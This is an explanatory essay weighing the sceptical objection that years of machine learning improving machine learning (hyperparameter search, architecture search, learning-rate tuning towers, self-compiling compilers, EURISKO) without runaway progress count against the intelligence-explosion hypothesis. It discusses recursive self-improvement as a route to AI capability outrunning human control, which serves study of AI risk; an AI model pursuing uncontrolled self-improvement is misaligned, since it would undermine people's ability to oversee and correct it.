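# Could routine machine learning tuning become self-improvement, and why has machine learning progress not run away?

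## What is the objection, and what does it compare?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the resulting program does well on examples, instead of a person writing the rules. Engineers have improved such systems for decades, mostly by small changes, and for much of that time they have used other programs to do part of the work. An old hypothesis holds that an AI system good enough at improving AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in which capability rises far beyond human level in a short time. Sceptics cite the ordinary practice as evidence against this hypothesis, because machine learning has been improving machine learning for years without causing an explosion.

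Whether this is a good argument depends on what engineers change when they improve a model and how closely those changes resemble the ones in the hypothesis. A very small model is enough to explain the engineering.

### What changes between two versions of a model

In *microgpt* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy trains a text-predicting network with 200 lines of code. The only training text is a list of 32,000 first names. Given the beginning of a name, the network assigns a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols: the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. The probabilities depend on 4,192 numbers, called the network's **weights**. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights.

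The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. At each step the program takes one name and computes the **loss**, which measures how badly the network predicted it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each correct next symbol, averaged over the name. A network that guesses evenly among 27 symbols has a loss of −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. The program then calculates whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, which means the network typically gives the correct symbol a probability of about 1 in 11, up from 1 in 27.

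This process does not adjust other numbers in the script. Karpathy fixed the number of layers at one and the number of steps at 1,000, and set the learning rate (the size of each nudge) to start at 0.01 and shrink on a fixed schedule. These are **hyperparameters**, settings that someone chooses before or outside training.

Most projects, unlike *microgpt*, set some text aside for checking, because a network that goes over the same text many times may memorise it and still predict new text badly. In *Running nanoGPT on a MacBook M2 to generate terrible Shakespeare*, Simon Willison used an earlier program of Karpathy's whose preparation script splits Shakespeare's text into 301,966 tokens (short chunks of text) for training and 36,059 for checking, called the **held-out data**. In *NanoGPT*, one user's description of a similar Shakespeare model, the loss is 1.12 on the training text and 1.48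 on the held-out text. The second figure is more trustworthy because the model was not trained on that text.

Hyperparameter tuning means trying different hyperparameters, by hand or by program, and keeping those that score best on held-out data. *NanoGPT toy version* (2023) changed the settings of a Shakespeare example and lowered its loss from 1.88 to 1.54. That is a real gain, but the loss alone does not show whether it came from better-chosen settings or from a bigger network that trained for longer. Engineers therefore also track **training compute**, the amount of calculation that training takes, often expressed as chips multiplied by time.

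Tuning is only one of the changes engineers make between versions of a model. They also change the training data, the design of the network, the rule that updates the weights, and the low-level code that runs on the chips. For example, *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)*, from the small studio sup computer, describes a network of about 10.7 million weights that fits its training text too closely. Later versions fix this with more text.

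*Recursive self-improvement*, by metacriticcapital, quotes an October 2025 LessWrong post that illustrates how far such changes can go. In early 2024, training the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to a loss of 3.28 took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. That loss is respectable for GPT-2 because it chooses among some 50,000 tokens rather than 27 symbols. By January 2025, a group of collaborators had cut the time to 3 minutes with a new update rule, arithmetic with fewer digits, extra connections between layers and many other changes. This reduced the chip time from six hours to 0.4. Most of the gain was in **algorithmic efficiency**, meaning how little computation is needed to reach a given level of performance, though some came from keeping the chips busier.

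### Good's argument

The hypothesis is much older than these networks. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow (quoted in Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*). Good thought that the first of these machines would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

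Good left one step implicit, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells it out: the process has to repeat. One system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each must be better than the last at the designing. Four terms help to keep the stages of this story apart:

- **Self-improvement** is a lasting change that a system makes to its own weights, code or training recipe and that raises its capability.
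- **Recursive self-improvement** is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement.
- A **runaway loop** is feedback strong enough that progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in outside inputs such as people and chips.
- An **intelligence explosion** is the hypothesised outcome of a runaway loop in AI research, with capability rising far beyond human level in a short time.

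Each of these can happen without the next. A system might improve itself once and then stop. Or it might get better at improving itself, but by less each time, so that the process is recursive yet still gradually stops.

Many writers use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Willison (2026) describes it on his weblog as "when AI systems help train their successors", which leaves open how much they help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work and the gains quickly fizzle out. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. If the loose definition is used, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, and its failure to explode looks like strong evidence for the objection. Anyone using the stricter definition first has to show that recursive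 self-improvement has happened.

"Explosion" also needs defining. Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the hypothesis, distinguishes absolute growth (how many units a quantity gains per year) from relative growth (what percentage it gains). A quantity that doubles every two years gains more units each year, but its percentage growth stays constant, and it takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents mean something faster. In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at month 18. Even without the infinity, this growth differs from steady doubling because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

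### The objection, premise by premise

The sceptic's argument then runs as follows.

1. People already use machine learning to improve machine learning.
2. They have done so for years.
3. No intelligence explosion followed.
4. So improvement of this kind does not lead to an intelligence explosion.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists two cases of researchers using AI to improve AI methods. In 2016 they used it to find better ways of adjusting a network's weights, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a network's running time. By 2017 Google had a system called AutoML that used machine learning to make other machine learning systems faster or more efficient. Google said it had already helped to design networks for recognising speech and images. An example of the reaction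 is the Tom's Hardware article *Google's AutoML AI Won't Destroy The World (Yet)*. AutoML is also the general name for programs that automate parts of building a model. *A Very Brief and Critical Discussion on AutoML* (2018) lists the human work these programs were meant to take over, from cleaning the data to choosing the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and concludes that a fully general AutoML faces many obstacles.

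Machine learning has progressed quickly, and Premise 3 does not deny this. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risk from advanced AI, say capabilities have grown rapidly over the past five years and ask whether to expect an acceleration. The objection therefore compares a record of fast progress, which people drove with growing budgets and more chips, with a prediction of progress that drives further progress and keeps getting faster. Only the predicted kind would count as the explosion that has not happened.

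The conclusion comes in stronger and weaker versions. François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library for neural networks, titled his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Thorstad makes the weaker claim that the hypothesis is physically possible, but its growth claims are extraordinary and its defenders have not supplied evidence to match. The weaker version is the better one to argue with, because years without an explosion can make a future one less likely but cannot prove that none will ever come. Those years are also an observation, which Good's argument lacked.

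### Tuning programs, and people with tools

Sceptics support premise 1 with two quite different bodies of evidence, and the argument changes with the choice.

One version of the objection cites automated tuning as evidence. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert recalls the immense excitement during his doctorate (2017 to 2022) about AutoML, programs that would find new network designs and settings by statistical search. "The hype never translated into changing my job," he writes. Lambert expects more from language models than he got from AutoML. He thinks they will take over settings and small experiments, then some design decisions, but that friction will reduce the gains at every stage. He argues that agents are good at raising a single score but much worse at balancing the many that matter in a leading model. Thousands of similar agents also tend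 to come up with similar ideas. He calls the result lossy self-improvement and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

The other version, which comes mainly from Chollet, covers all of research, with people in charge and machines as their tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) quotes the central claim of Chollet's essay: "The recursive loop has been in action for a long time". Chollet thinks the ability to design AI lies mainly in what a civilisation has built up outside any one brain, in its books, computers, mathematics and software. Researchers already use these to make better ones, so he sees a cleverer machine as one more component in an existing loop.

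Chollet had reached the same conclusion five years earlier with a different argument. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science progresses linearly even though each generation builds on the results of the last and the number of scientists grows exponentially. In an interview clip from AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he explained that no system exists in isolation, so when one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck.

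Thorstad gives figures for the mechanisms. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Ideas also get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept transistor counts doubling regularly only by adding large amounts of labour and money, while their research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Drugs and chips are not machine learning, so the comparison is only suggestive. But these examples give the second version a reason why feedback should fade, which the record alone does not provide. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has progressed linearly in recent history, but he blames human institutions and would not expect a single unified machine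 to have the same problem.

The version about automated tuning plainly describes programs improving programs, but tuning is a small part of what engineers do. The version about research as a whole includes all of their work, but people do most of the improving, and the hypothesis is about what happens when they no longer have to.

### Where the argument is open to challenge

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion assumes that past improvement, such as tuning, is the kind of improvement Good had in mind, but it may not be. Good began with a machine that designs machines better than any person can, and a program that picks learning rates falls far short of that. Yudkowsky thinks that Chollet's definition covers every process with a positive feedback loop, and he calls the reasoning an example of the fallacy "precedented, therefore harmless". A sceptic can answer that no sharp line separates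 choosing a learning rate from writing the training code, and that anyone who sees a difference in kind should say where it begins.

Even if routine tuning counts as self-improvement, the lack of runaway progress is evidence against the hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicted otherwise. If each improvement leads to only a little further improvement, believers and sceptics should both expect the gains to die away, and years of waiting would not favour either side. The objection therefore depends on how strong the feedback has been, and whether it was ever strong enough to test the hypothesis.

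Premise 3 also describes the record only up to a certain date. Chollet was writing in 2017, and Lambert's disappointment with AutoML ended in 2022. In November 2026 Salvaggio, himself a sceptic, reported a METR estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had advanced as far in one year as they would earlier have advanced in two. A doubling of pace at one company is far from an explosion, and it is consistent with premise 3 as written. But many sceptics rely on the stronger claim that using AI to develop AI has not accelerated progress at all, and that claim has to be checked again each year.

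## What does automated tuning gain, and why does it level off?

Automated tuning has a simple mathematical form, and the form alone explains a good deal about how much it can gain. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, describe it as one optimisation wrapped around another. The inner one is ordinary training, with the hyperparameters fixed. The outer one chooses the hyperparameters, written λ, so that the trained network does as well as possible on held-out data:

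λ* = the λ in Λ that makes Ψ(λ) smallest

Here Ψ(λ) is the average held-out loss of a network trained with settings λ, and Λ is the **search space**, the set of all settings the program may choose from. Nobody has a formula for Ψ, so to find its value for any one choice of settings, the program has to train a network with them and score it. Tuning methods differ in how they pick the settings to try and in how much training they do with each.

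### The search methods

The simplest method is **grid search**. A person lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and the program tries every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. With five values for each, six hyperparameters require 5⁶ = 15,625 training runs, and seven require 78,125.

**Random search** draws each setting at random from a range. It wastes fewer runs than a grid when only some of the hyperparameters matter. Suppose the learning rate matters and a second setting does not. A grid of nine runs, three values by three, tests only three learning rates, while nine random runs test nine. Bergstra and Bengio took eight image-classification problems on which earlier researchers had tuned small networks with grids of about 100 runs, and found that 8 random runs did as well or better. On each problem, only one to four of the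 seven hyperparameters had much effect. The learning rate always did, but the others that mattered differed from problem to problem, so nobody could have designed a good grid in advance.

Unlike either of those methods, **Bayesian optimisation** uses the scores from earlier runs. After each run, it fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict the loss, with a margin of uncertainty, for every setting not yet tried. It then runs the setting with the largest expected improvement on the best result to date. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network. On the hardest deep belief network problems, sequential methods like this found significantly better results than any previously reported.

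Another way to save computation is to stop weak runs early. In **successive halving**, the program starts many runs, trains each one briefly, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. The original version drops half each time, but other fractions work too. Suppose the program starts 256 runs with one pass through the data each, keeps the best quarter at every stage, and trains those until they have had four times as many passes. The last remaining run ends with 256 passes, and the whole process takes 1,024. Training all 256 runs for 256 passes each would take 65,536.

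Stopping runs early can eliminate a slow starter that would have won. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, trained four network designs to the end and ranked them along the way. The design in last place after 300 passes finished second after 3,600, and one of the two tied for second finished last. A refinement called **Hyperband** hedges against this risk by running several contests, from one that drops runs very early to one that lets every run finish.

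**Population-based training** uses similar culling to tune hyperparameters that should change during training. It trains many networks in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of the worst networks with copies from the best, then slightly alters the copied hyperparameters. This produces a trained network and a hyperparameter schedule that nobody had to specify in advance.

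Finally, the program can also tune the network's design, which is called **neural architecture search**. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network, the controller, to write out designs for others. The program trained each design, and the controller learned to propose better ones by using their held-out scores as rewards. Li and Talwalkar estimate that the search for a language-model design took about 10,000 processor-days. Later methods let all candidate designs share a single set of weights, which reduced the computation to roughly that of training one network. Of all these methods, architecture search best fits the sceptic's first premise, because a neural network is designing neural networks.

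### Diminishing returns, with numbers

How many random trials are enough? If a fraction p of the search space is good enough, one trial misses it with probability 1 − p, and T independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

The probability that at least one of sixty random trials lands in the best 5% of settings is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This holds for any number of hyperparameters and any shape of Ψ, and it explains much of random search's good reputation.

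This result is weaker than it sounds, however. A setting in the best 5% beats 95% of what the same search would draw, but its loss may still be far from the best possible. If the person setting up the search chose poor ranges, sixty trials will very probably find one of the better settings in a poor collection. Aiming higher also takes many more trials, about 300 for a 95% chance of landing in the best 1% and about 3,000 for the best 0.1%.

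Turning ranks into scores requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and higher scores are better, the expected best of many independent draws is a standard calculation.

| Random trials | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
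| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

The expected best result keeps rising, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 takes 9,900 more training runs and raises the expected best by 1.34 standard deviations, about half of what the first 100 gave. Doubling the gain from the first 100 would take roughly two million trials in total.

Even this is too generous in the long run, because a bell curve has no upper end and a held-out loss does have a floor. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, worked out what happens close to that floor. Near the best settings, they argue, Ψ is shaped like a bowl, with some random noise on top because the same settings give slightly different networks on different runs. Leaving the noise aside, the chance that a random trial reaches a loss of y or lower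 is

F(y) = ((y − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2)

In this formula, α is the lowest loss that any setting in the search space can reach, β is the highest loss that the formula covers, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in the search space that affect the loss near the optimum. Combined with the rule for the best of many trials, the formula implies that after k trials the typical gap between the best loss so far and α is proportional to k^(−2/γ). Running ten times as many trials closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap when γ = 2 and about two-thirds of it when γ = 4. For any γ, the total gain can't exceed the difference between the first trial's loss and α.

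Lourie, He and Cho checked the noisy version of the formula by training 1,024 networks in each of three settings: a language model with 33 million weights, a text classifier and an image classifier. After the first one or two trials, the formula matched the actual progress of random search. A better search method can approach α in fewer runs but cannot get below it.

The search space limits what tuning can gain, so going further requires enlarging the space. Bergstra and Bengio enlarged theirs slightly by adding options for rescaling or compressing the input images. Many of the new options were harmful, so random search needed 32 trials rather than 8 to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better networks than the narrower search had. The program ran both searches, but people had to think of the new options. No number of trials over learning rates and layer counts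 would have produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, unless someone had first added options that made it possible.

### What careful tuning achieved

The gains below that ceiling were often larger than researchers expected. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* had already credited several advances in image classification to better settings for existing techniques rather than new ones. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested whether the same was true of language models, image generators and architecture search itself.

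*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three network designs. One was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a 1997 design that newer ones had supposedly overtaken. The others were the recurrent highway network, a recent human design, and the design that Zoph and Le's search had found. Google's Bayesian tuner tuned all three in the same way, using about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The paper measured performance by **perplexity**, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose evenly among 60 words.

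On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the best published perplexities were 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for the searched design. After tuning, an LSTM with 24 million weights reached 58.3. Tuning also improved the highway network to 62.2 and the searched design to 59.7, but the older LSTM now had the lowest perplexity of the three. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), from a parallel project, reported 57.3 for an ordinary LSTM.

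Tuning explains only part of the improvement. Melis and colleagues also gave the LSTM two recent techniques, one that shares weights between its input and output layers and one that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Perplexity rose to 63.2 without the first and to 64.5 without the second. Their results on a second collection of text, Wikitext-2, isolate the effect of tuning better. A one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 there with the settings found for the Penn Treebank, and 65.9 after retuning at the same size.

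Melis and colleagues also measured how much the tuner's choices reflected lucky runs. When they retrained with the same settings but new random starts, perplexity on the Penn Treebank varied by about 0.4, and the chosen runs were about one standard deviation better than the average of their repeats. They concluded that only differences of around 1.0 or more were robust. The lead over the highway network is well above that. On a third collection of text, however, the three designs were nearly level and slightly behind the best published results, probably because training was much shorter.

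The searched design did worse than the LSTM on new text, scoring 69.8 on Wikitext-2 against the LSTM's 65.9 (lower is better). Melis and colleagues suspected that the search had fitted the design too closely to the Penn Treebank. A program that keeps whatever scores best on one collection will partly fit the peculiarities of that collection, and further searching makes this worse.

Image generation had a similar problem with rival claims. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of one network that produces images and another that tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many versions. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tested seven of them on four collections of images, using comparable network designs and 100 random hyperparameter settings for each version. The score was a distance between the statistics of generated and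 real images, so lower was better. Reproducing the experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics chip.

No version had the best score on every dataset. One called WGAN GP had the best score on photographs of faces (30.0, against 65.6 for the original GAN) and the worst of the seven on handwritten digits (20.3, against 6.7 for the best version). Lucic and colleagues found that a "bad" version with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They concluded that improvements could come from computation and tuning more than from new algorithms. The gap on faces is too wide to call all the versions equal, but a researcher who tuned a new version more than its rivals could easily have credited the new algorithm with gains that came from tuning. Tuning with Bayesian optimisation gave them about the same results as random search.

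Li and Talwalkar applied the test to architecture search. Earlier papers had compared their methods with random searches that tried only one design, or eight. Li and Talwalkar's random search dropped weak candidates early and tried more than 300 designs in two days on one graphics chip. Its best language model reached a perplexity of 56.4 on the Penn Treebank, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the random search reached an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS.

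A more elaborate method, DARTS, still did better on the language task with 55.7. Li and Talwalkar got 55.5 by adding weight sharing to random search, but a repeat with different random starts gave 56.5, so differences this small mean little. A human-designed LSTM with a more flexible output layer had already reached 54.4. On these two tasks, then, sophisticated search added little to a fair random search of the same space. It may help more where good designs are rare.

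These studies found that tuning sometimes gained more than new designs did. But the gains were largest where tuning had been neglected, and little improvement remained once every competing design had been tuned with the same care. For example, the design from Zoph and Le's search had already gone through a grid search, and Melis and colleagues could improve it only a little.

### Tuning when each trial is expensive

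The language models that Melis and colleagues tuned had at most 46 million weights. Nobody can afford to train a leading model 1,500 times to find a good learning rate, so engineers tune small models thoroughly and carry the settings over to large ones.

One common rule for this is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. It adjusts each layer's starting weights and update sizes to the layer's width, so that the best learning rate stays about the same as the network gets wider. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses μP to apply a learning rate found at width 48 to wider networks. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tests the rule on two designs, each at widths of 256 and 1,024 and with three random starts. The same learning rate worked best in all 12 cases. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the test compared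 only three learning rates in each case and training lasted only 2,000 steps.

Hyperparameters are easier to transfer across network width than across other dimensions of scale. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the transfer rules to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training, and finds that the best settings for a short run need adjustment for a long one.

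Larger models may need less tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) drew random hyperparameter settings for language models of different sizes and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% for a model with 4 million weights to 28.1% for one with 134 million. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding such a setting takes about 36 random trials for the smaller model and about 9 for the larger. The effective number of hyperparameters also fell as models grew, eventually to one.

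Lourie, Cho and colleagues found the opposite problem with small models. Researchers use **scaling laws**, formulas fitted to small models, to predict how loss falls as models and data grow. When the team tried 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law at all, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Much of the value of tuning today may therefore lie in making small experiments reliable enough for researchers to choose the right ideas to scale up.

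Some new training methods also offer smaller gains than claimed when they are compared with well-tuned older ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers, the rules that turn a loss into changes to the weights. Published papers had claimed that newer optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the usual choice. Against a carefully tuned AdamW, the best of them were 1.4 times faster for models with 100 million weights and only 1.1 times faster for models with 1.2 billion.

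All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the trends could change at larger sizes. If the trends continue, tuning will add little to a final run that already uses a well-chosen recipe. Even a 10% saving is worth a lot of money on a very expensive run, but a laboratory can make that saving only once.

### Tuning the tuner

When tuning levels off, people could try to improve the tuner, which has settings of its own. Random search needs ranges, successive halving needs a rule for how many runs to drop and when, and Bayesian optimisation needs a statistical model. Li and Talwalkar call these settings meta-hyperparameters. Their weight-sharing search had four main ones, including the number of passes through the data and the size of the shared network, and they adjusted them in steps before they got their best result. A program could make these adjustments too,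 but it would have its own settings to tune, and so on without end.

Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, built such a tower and measured what each level adds. The first level works like this. In symbols, an ordinary training step for weights w and loss f is:

w_new = w − α × (slope of f with respect to w)

The step size α is the learning rate. Since the new weights depend on α, the program can also calculate how the loss would have changed with a slightly different α, and can nudge α in the helpful direction:

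α_new = α − κ × (slope of f with respect to α)

For this simple training rule, the second slope depends on whether successive steps point the same way. If two successive steps point in roughly the same direction, the steps are too small and α goes up, and if they point in opposite directions, the program has overshot and α goes down. The constant κ is a learning rate for the learning rate. A third level can adjust κ in the same way, and a fourth can adjust the third level's constant. Standard software calculates all the slopes automatically.

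Chandra and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, training it with one pass through the data. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the network got 77.5% of the test digits right. With one level of tuning, it got 88.4%, and the learning rate rose to 0.145. When they started again with the rate fixed at 0.145 and no tuner, it got 88.8%. Adam, a better optimiser than the plain rule, got 91.1% with its usual settings, 94.4% when a second copy of Adam tuned it, and 94.8% when they restarted it with the settings the second copy had found.

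The restarts show that the first level contributed only a few good numbers, and that the tuner was no longer needed once those were known.

Further levels helped in a different way, by making lower starting rates workable. Chandra and colleagues gave every level the same starting rate and varied that rate. Each new level let them start about ten times lower and still get a good result, but the benefit ran out after five or six levels. Extra levels did not help when the starting rate was too high, and every tower did badly above 100. Each level added a small, constant amount of time per training step, even in towers of fifty levels.

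So a taller tower reduces the harm from a bad first guess, but at best it finds the learning rate that a patient person would have found by trial and error. More levels can always be added with little extra computation, but the process converges because every level serves the same goal within the same search space. Chandra and colleagues tested this on a single small network and left larger models for later. Their tuner also followed the loss on the training data, which would not by itself show whether the network was memorising its examples.

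### A first attempt to read the record

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong forum post, considers what experience of this kind implies for an intelligence explosion. It takes its model from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report that compares the process to nuclear fission. In this model, the outcome depends on k, the amount of further intelligence that one extra unit of intelligence makes it possible to gain. Growth explodes if k is above 1, but if k is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last and intelligence levels off at some maximum. The post looks for evidence about k in machine learning as it stood nearly a decade after the report.

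The post's main evidence is scaling laws, which show that each further improvement in loss takes ever more computation and data. The post infers from them that k is below 1, at least for progress from scaling alone. It also discusses language models that train further on their own best answers, and its author guesses, with 65% confidence, that repeated rounds would bring diminishing returns. The post briefly reports that architecture search and attempts to learn better optimisers had not been very successful and that no automatically designed method was in widespread use, but it adds that models that could write code might soon change that.

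The inference from scaling laws is weaker than it looks. A scaling law relates loss to the computation that people supply, but it does not measure how much a lower loss helps to obtain more computation or find a better algorithm. The post gives the effect on obtaining computation as its main uncertainty. A footnote adds that k probably changes with intelligence, so a value from weak systems may not hold for strong ones.

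The poor record of automated design does not settle the value of k either. Google's AutoML was a partial exception, but the post is right that little had come into wide use. The tuning studies suggest this was because the programs searched spaces that people had built around designs they already knew were good, where even random search soon found most of the available gains. The levelling off is therefore good evidence about searches of a fixed space, but much weaker evidence about a system that could add to the space.

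## What separates a tuned system from one that improves itself?

A program that could enlarge its own search space would get past the limits of ordinary tuning, but it would not necessarily improve itself. Imagine one that invents new options for an image classifier, such as a kind of layer that nobody had thought of. The classifiers get better, while the program remains exactly as good at inventing options as it was before. Four questions help to place cases like this:

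1. Does the change last after the task is over?
2. Does it alter the system that made it?
3. Does it raise general capability, or only speed or a single score?
4. Does it make the next improvement easier to find?

The first three questions test for self-improvement, and the fourth tests whether it is recursive.

Recent surveys use similar criteria. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for further work and improvement. A chatbot that corrects its own mistake does not meet this definition, because it does not keep the correction for the next conversation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026)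 defines self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

Researchers can measure whether one improvement makes the next one easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares a system with the successor it helped produce. The successor shows **positive recursive gain** if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Suppose a model needed 100 training runs to find a change that saves 5% of training compute. The gain is positive if its successor finds another 5% in 80 runs, but not if it needs 120. *From Grind to Grasp* counts this as recursive self-improvement only if the gain stays positive over several generations.

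This is a demanding standard, because the easy improvements are usually found first. A successor might be a better researcher and still need 120 runs because the remaining improvements are harder to find. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a way to separate the researcher's skill from the difficulty of the remaining improvements. The experimenter gives the old and new improvers the same learner and budget, and sees which one produces the better learner. As a further control, the experimenter repeats the whole process with the original improver kept fixed. If the results are just as good, the changes to the improver contributed nothing.

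### Three ordinary cases

| | Does the change last? | Does it alter its maker? | Is the gain general? | Is the next gain easier to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tuned image classifier | Yes | No | No, one score | No |
| A language model that tunes another model | Yes | No | Depends on the other model | No |
| A model whose successor inherits the gain | Yes | Yes, across generations | Needs testing | Needs testing |

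The classifier's tuner learns something during a search, since Bayesian optimisation makes better predictions by its fiftieth trial than by its fifth. But those predictions concern one classifier on one collection of images, and the tuner's method for making them stays the same. The classifier sorts photographs and cannot tune anything, so improving it does not improve the tuner.

A language model could do the tuning more flexibly, by writing new options into the training code instead of choosing from a list. But improving classifiers does not change the model's own weights, so it starts each project with the same ability. However, if the model saves a record of what worked and reads it next time, the model and its notes together form a system that has changed itself, even with the same weights.

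Now suppose the language model finds a better learning-rate schedule for language models, and a laboratory uses it to train the next one. The finding is still only a few numbers in a training script, but this time the model that benefits from it will also do the next search. That model may not search any better, however. If the laboratory uses the schedule to train an equally capable model for less money, this helps the next search only if the savings pay for more experiments. If the laboratory spends the same compute and gets a more capable model, that model may have improved at writing poetry rather than at machine learning research. To find out, the laboratory would have to compare how well the two models search.

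### A compiler that compiles itself

A **compiler** translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges the instructions so the program runs faster. Since a compiler is a program, it can compile its own code, and the new copy will do the same work in less time. Say the original takes ten minutes to compile a large program and the optimised copy takes six.

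If the optimised copy then compiles the compiler's code again, the result is another copy that takes six minutes, because the translation depends on the methods written in the code, and those have not changed. The standard build of GCC, a widely used compiler, uses this as a check. GCC compiles itself twice in succession, and the build fails if the two results differ.

When an optimising compiler compiles itself, the change lasts and alters the system that made it. But the compiler only becomes faster, and lack of speed was not what held up the next improvement. That would require a new optimisation method, which people have to write.

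*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares such a compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The bond raises total earnings after t years from 100,000t to 100,500t dollars, which is still linear growth. If the person instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest, the holding after t years is 100,000 × 1.04^t dollars. This growth is exponential because the reinvested interest earns interest too.

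Yudkowsky also suggests telling the two kinds of process apart by adding to the accumulated result from outside and seeing whether the rate of progress changes. He applied this test to the claim that chip-making was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He guessed that the time between doublings would rise from eighteen months to nineteen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and fall to seventeen if they were given sealed computers from 2018. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and lose little time. Neither had measurements from inside Intel, so the guess may be wrong, but the test is a good one. The equivalent test for AI is how much a laboratory would slow down if its staff had to use year-old models.

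### EURISKO, which revised its own rules

Douglas Lenat's early-1980s program EURISKO is a harder case because it could change its own methods. Yudkowsky wrote in *Recursion, Magic*, another of the 2008 posts, that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

EURISKO grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, which explored mathematics by following a large stock of **heuristics**. These were rules of thumb about which topics to pursue, which experiments to perform and which results were interesting. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Rules suited to exploring sets, for instance, may be little help with prime numbers. It seemed simple to fix this by having the program explore heuristics too, and find better ones the way it had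 found mathematical concepts.

This was much harder than expected. AM had made new concepts by slightly changing short pieces of Lisp, the programming language Lenat wrote it in. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to the code for a mathematical concept often produced another sensible concept, but the same kind of change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense.

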